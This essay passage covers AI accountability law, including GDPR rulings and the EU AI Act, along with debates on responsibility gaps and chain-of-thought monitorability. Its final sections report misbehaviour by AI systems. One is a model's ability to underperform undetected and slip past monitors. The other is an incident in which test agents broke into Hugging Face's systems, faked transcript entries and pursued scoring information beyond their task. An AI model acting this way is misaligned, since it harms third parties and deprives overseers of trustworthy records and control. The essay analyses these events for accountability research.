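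The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR leaves a large gap, because most knowledge-based systems of the 1980s only gave advice. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Article 22 therefore still applies when a lender's employee makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score. It doesn't cover a physician who actually weighs a program's advice, even if that advice is obscure.

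In February 2025 the Court ruled on how much a company has to explain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested she might not be able to pay. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not.

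Suppose applicants need a score of 600 and a customer gets 580. The agency might tell her that she would have scored 610 if she had lived at her address for five years instead of one. If she has lived there for six, she can correct the mistake. This answer comes from replaying the decision with one element changed, and it is far more useful to her than the formula. But she still doesn't learn why time at an address should matter, which she may also want to dispute.

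The Court also addressed trade secrets, which had worried Goebel and colleagues. A company that wants to keep information secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The ruling puts some pressure on designers, since a company can't give the explanation if it can't work out how its scores depend on the data. But the ruling applies only after a decision about a person, so it wouldn't help an operator who needs to understand a machine before it acts.

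### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 comes closest to turning the demands of the 1980s into design requirements. Its definition of AI includes systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, so a modern MYCIN could fall under it. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness, and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Three articles matter most here. The Act calls the organisation that uses a system the deployer:

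| Article | What it requires | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12, record-keeping | The system can automatically log events throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. | A record of the reasoning, or one complete enough for a replay |
| 13, transparency | Deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limits. | A right for users to inspect or change the system's knowledge |
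| 14, human oversight | People can understand the system's limits, notice problems, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. | A minimum time to decide, and a tolerable alternative to stopping |

The EU AI Act generally requires companies to keep a system's logs for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate an immediate injury, such as a burn from a relief valve, but not one that appears years later. The Act lists what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. For most other systems, a manufacturer could probably comply with a log that shows what the system did but doesn't allow anyone to reconstruct why.

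Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires instructions for the deployer, so a hospital would receive them but its patients would not. Article 86 partly makes up for this. People seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 14 reflects some of what Bainbridge and Woods found, including people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these provisions cover more of the conditions of control than a bare requirement for a human in the loop would. But a safety driver in a self-driving car could have training, authority and a stop button and still be unable to watch for rare failures hour after hour. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether such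 an arrangement meets the Act's requirement for effective oversight.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that this law had entered into force.

The Act may discourage the open architectures that Fischer and Herczeg wanted. A deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider, the company that put it on the market. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but a hospital that wants to correct a dangerous rule would first have to find out whether the correction counts as substantial. If it might, the hospital's lawyers may well advise leaving the rule alone and reporting it to the provider.

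## Whether the requirements can be met for systems that learn

The proposals of the 1980s assumed that people had written a system's knowledge in readable units, such as rules or forms, and that the system reasoned by applying them. MYCIN could answer HOW questions by printing rules because it had used those rules to reach its conclusion. An investigator could ask who had set a relief valve's threshold at 8 bar because a person had chosen that value.

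Most of today's prominent AI systems are neural networks, which learn from examples, and they meet neither assumption.

### Written and learned knowledge

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the output to other units. During training, a program compares the network's output for each example with the right answer and adjusts the weights to bring the output slightly closer to that answer.

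Here is one adjustment with invented numbers. A single unit, which only adds, estimates whether some bacteria are streptococci. Its two inputs are whether the bacteria grow in chains and whether the infection began in the throat. Both are true, so both inputs are 1. The weights are 0.2 and 0.5, which gives an output of 0.7, but the right answer is 1. If the program corrects each weight by a tenth of the error, both weights rise by 0.03, and the new output is:

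0.23 + 0.53 = 0.76

After training on thousands of examples, the unit may predict well, but nobody chose its weights, so nobody can explain why one of them is 0.53 and not 0.6. With a single unit, we could still read 0.53 as the strength of the evidence from the throat. In a large network, each unit's output goes into many others, so the effect of any weight depends on the other weights. A fact such as the danger of tetracycline to young children's teeth may be spread over many weights, so a specialist could not look it up and correct it in one place.

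Matthias points out in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people also can't see what knowledge a network lacks. A physician could have searched MYCIN's rules for fluid loss and found that none mentioned it. With a network, the physician has to try test cases, which reveal only the omissions somebody thought to test for. Researchers have since found ways to identify some of what influences a network's output, but these methods fall well short of providing a readable list of its knowledge.

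### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias worked at the computing centre of the University of Kassel. He argued that with some learning machines it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for what the machine does:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it.
2. They have control over it only if they can predict how it will behave.
3. Nobody can predict what a machine will do in a particular case if it keeps learning while in use.
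4. So nobody is responsible for what it does in that case.

He based the link between control and prediction on how we treat ordinary products. An operating manual describes what the machine will do, and so transfers control and responsibility from the manufacturer to the operator. Everybody knows how a candle should behave without reading a manual. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle properly is therefore responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Nobody can write an accurate manual for a machine that keeps changing as it learns.

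One of his examples is a system that controls the lifts in a tall office building. It learns by trying different ways of sending the lifts around and keeping those that shorten the average wait. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the software had changed its own settings since delivery, and that the error wasn't a defect because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Even a mathematical proof that the average wait will eventually reach its minimum wouldn't guarantee this executive a short wait.

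Adding a human supervisor doesn't always help. Matthias mentions a program for diagnosing lung cancer from microscope images, meant for places without an experienced pathologist. If a pathologist were there to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. He also thinks society can't realistically give up learning machines, because simpler programs can't do the same work.

It is doubtful that control requires prediction. The lift manufacturer can't predict who will wait longest, but it can add an ordinary rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited three minutes. That is a form of control, but it only prevents harms that somebody foresaw, so Thompson's doubts about unforeseen cases remain.

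Matthias also dismisses statistical predictions too quickly. He is right that if 97% of lifts perform within 1% of their best, this guarantees nothing about any one lift. But a company that sells 1,000 of them relying on this figure should expect about 30 to do worse, even if it can't say which ones. In a footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warnings, but calls this a different point. That point matters most for unlimited responsibility, which makes people answer for putting a system into use.

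### Four kinds of gap

"Responsible" can mean several things, and a gap in one kind of responsibility needn't be a gap in the others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish the following:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | An avoidable car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
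| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor who can't give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability and motivation to prevent harm | Engineers who look only at the technical benefits |

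They think Matthias dealt only with culpability. They also argue that learning machines didn't create this gap, since large organisations can do harm for which no individual is clearly to blame. Similarly, Goebel and colleagues found that responsibility for expert systems was hard to assign even though specialists could read the rules. Learning makes the problem worse by giving more people a good excuse.

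The distinction also affects the remedies. An agency that can't find anyone to blame for a wrong decision may still be able to explain it, and a manufacturer can compensate a victim without explaining what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore doubt that explainable AI or new liability laws will be enough by themselves. An engineer who cares only about technical benefits, for example, won't become more careful just because the system prints its reasons.

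### Answering for the decision to use a system

A more direct reply to Matthias is that whoever puts an unpredictable system to work is responsible for that choice, and therefore for its consequences. This applies unlimited responsibility to systems that learn. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) takes a similar position. Coeckelbergh assumes that machines can't be responsible, so responsibility stays with the people who develop and use them. He acknowledges that this leaves open which people are responsible, and whether they can take responsibility for a system that acts too fast for anyone to intervene.

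Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that answering for the choice of system is enough. In their example, a fully automated hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, last because of her race and gender. She can try to blame the people who built or bought the system, but there may be too many of them to single anyone out. Perhaps none of them could have foreseen this result. They may have chosen the least biased system anyone could build, in which case they seem to have done nothing wrong. April still has good reason to want somebody who can admit the wrong and make amends.

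These objections are stronger against blaming the employer than against requiring it to answer questions about its decision. An employer that buys the least biased system available can expect some bias to remain. April can ask why it accepted that bias, how it checked for biased results and what it will do for her now, even if the answers are good. Baum and colleagues find this weaker kind of responsibility helpful, but they think a victim of discrimination should also be able to resent and blame someone. It is unclear how to settle whether she is entitled to that.

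Their own solution is to leave the final decision to a person, a manager called Herbert. But his presence isn't enough, because people are responsible for an action only if they can know what they are doing. Someone who turns on a light and, through a fault nobody could have foreseen, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the death. If Herbert follows the system's recommendation without knowing its basis, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her.

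Herbert has a further problem if he disagrees with the system. Suppose he places April among the three best applicants and the system doesn't. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which without the system's reasons, so his decision is arbitrary either way. Baum and colleagues conclude that a recommendation without reasons is pointless when he and the system agree, because it changes nothing, and undermines his responsibility when they disagree.

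Baum and colleagues concede that a system's past record may sometimes settle a disagreement. This exception seems important, because physicians rely on laboratory tests that they couldn't explain in detail but whose error rates they know. But as Baum and colleagues point out, such a record is hard to establish for hiring, where nobody can easily check whether the best applicant got the job. They also accept that full automation may be justified if a machine is clearly better than people and there is no time to hand over a decision, as might become true of self-driving cars. They don't extend this to autonomous weapons.

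Baum and colleagues want the person making a decision to receive an explanation, but Coeckelbergh argues that this person also owes an explanation to anyone the decision affects. On his view, April is entitled to reasons even if Herbert had good grounds for trusting the system. An explanation that helps Herbert may be useless to her, for example if understanding it requires knowing how the company usually ranks applicants.

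Coeckelbergh adds that people can trace responsibility only if they have a record of how the system came about. For a learning system, this includes who supplied, collected, sold and processed the data. Such a record could partly replace the authors' names that MYCIN's designers stored with each rule. Although no one writes a learning system's weights directly, the record can identify who chose the examples that shaped them.

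### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. It is easier to read than a list of rules and seems to offer a way round the problem of unreadable weights, but most of the calculation behind each word never appears in it. MYCIN printed the rules its inference engine had used, whereas a language model uses its weights to calculate both its reasoning and its answer. The text can still influence the answer, because the model uses its earlier words as input when it generates the next ones.

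An investigator can check a model's written reasoning by rerunning a decision with one element changed. Suppose a hiring model rejects an applicant and writes that she lacks management experience. Because the model's output varies by chance, the investigator runs it 100 times on her application and 100 times on a copy with a different postcode. If it rejects her in 80 of the first set and 30 of the second, the postcode clearly affects the decision, and the written reasoning is incomplete if it never mentions the postcode.

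In 2025 several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper on using chains of thought to oversee AI systems. According to Gizmodo, they called this method valuable but "fragile". Later OpenAI research found that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought. This was encouraging, because a model that can't control this text would have trouble keeping anything out of it.

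OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model's monitorability had decreased compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a person or program reading a model's output can detect misbehaviour. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the technical documentation as calling the decrease "substantial".

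Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide what it was doing, so they show an ability to do so rather than a tendency. The company found no evidence that Astra was concealing messages in innocent-looking text. It also reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Astra may have behaved better, but if the monitors relied partly on its written reasoning, some of the decrease could have come from reasoning that revealed less.

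Astra's design also worried some safety experts. It uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers of the network several times and so can do more computation without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reported that the experts were less concerned about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

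OpenAI tested whether a monitor could catch a model misbehaving, but a physician wants to know why the model recommended a particular drug for a particular patient. A chain of thought might expose every attempt at sabotage and still leave out the symptom that decided a diagnosis. Readable reasoning can also get worse from one version of a model to the next, as it did here, so a company that relies on it to meet the EU AI Act's transparency rules would have to retest it with each new model.

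### Reconstructing an incident at OpenAI

Reconstruction seems easier than transparency, because nobody has to understand a network to run it again. A company can keep a copy of the weights, which take the place of the knowledge base. If the network keeps learning in use, as Matthias's lift system does, the company also has to record each change to them. If it records the inputs, the starting state and the random choices as well, an investigator could in principle replay what the network did.

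A recent incident shows how much people can learn from good records without a replay. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by running commands on a computer. Three outside researchers, two of whom worked at the nonprofit research organisation METR, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

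They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. These records answered some questions much better than others:

| Question | What the investigators found | What remained uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol. | Whether other models played a small part |
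| Were the records complete? | The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. | What was in the missing parts and in messages sent elsewhere |
| When did things happen? | The investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones. | The exact time of most actions |
| Were the entries true? | At least 96 transcripts contained faked entries, all apparently small tests. | Whether there were subtler fakes |
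| Why did many agents stop at once? | They stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. | The cause |

The faked entries are a serious problem for anyone who relies on logs. The agents had found ways to make a transcript show a different command or result from the real one. Linking the entries with digests wouldn't have exposed this, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them. OpenAI copied the main message store on 20 July, after agents had gained access that might have let them alter it. METR thought alteration was unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

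People couldn't read all this in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The copies wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The copies also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators didn't catch any of them lying but weren't confident they would have noticed.

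The hardest question was why the agents had joined the attack. METR had the analysis program classify the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most of them had several:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the program that would score the test, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
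| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever opportunities came up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The program classified learning about the scoring as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30%. The investigators thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they had no time to check the classifications carefully.

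The agents' written reasoning makes it unlikely that they simply misunderstood the instructions. In the transcripts the investigators checked, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and the investigators found none that concluded it was an intended part of the test.

But even a complete and truthful set of transcripts wouldn't settle the question. An agent may write down three reasons without indicating which would have been enough, or leave out something that affected its behaviour. One researcher suggested that the agents cooperated because OpenAI had trained them to work together in certain cases. METR also thought the test had contributed, since many of its tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

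Replay could help to separate these explanations. An investigator could take an agent's transcript up to the moment it joined the attack, remove every mention of the scoring, give the edited transcript to the model, and see how often the model still joins. The investigators couldn't run this test, the most useful one, on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just taken part in an attack. OpenAI didn't delete the model, so someone may be able to run the test later on an isolated computer.

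Replaying one decision would still not explain how the model came to respond this way. To explain that, investigators would have to study its training, which was outside the agreed scope. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The records also show decisions that people made. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded a shared server and caused an outage, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server on 6 July, approved the restart of experiments on 7 July, and then launched tens of thousands of agents that could all reach the new server. People at OpenAI can explain why they thought this was safe, even if the agents' motives remain partly unknown. METR didn't assess whether those reasons were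 good, because the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards.
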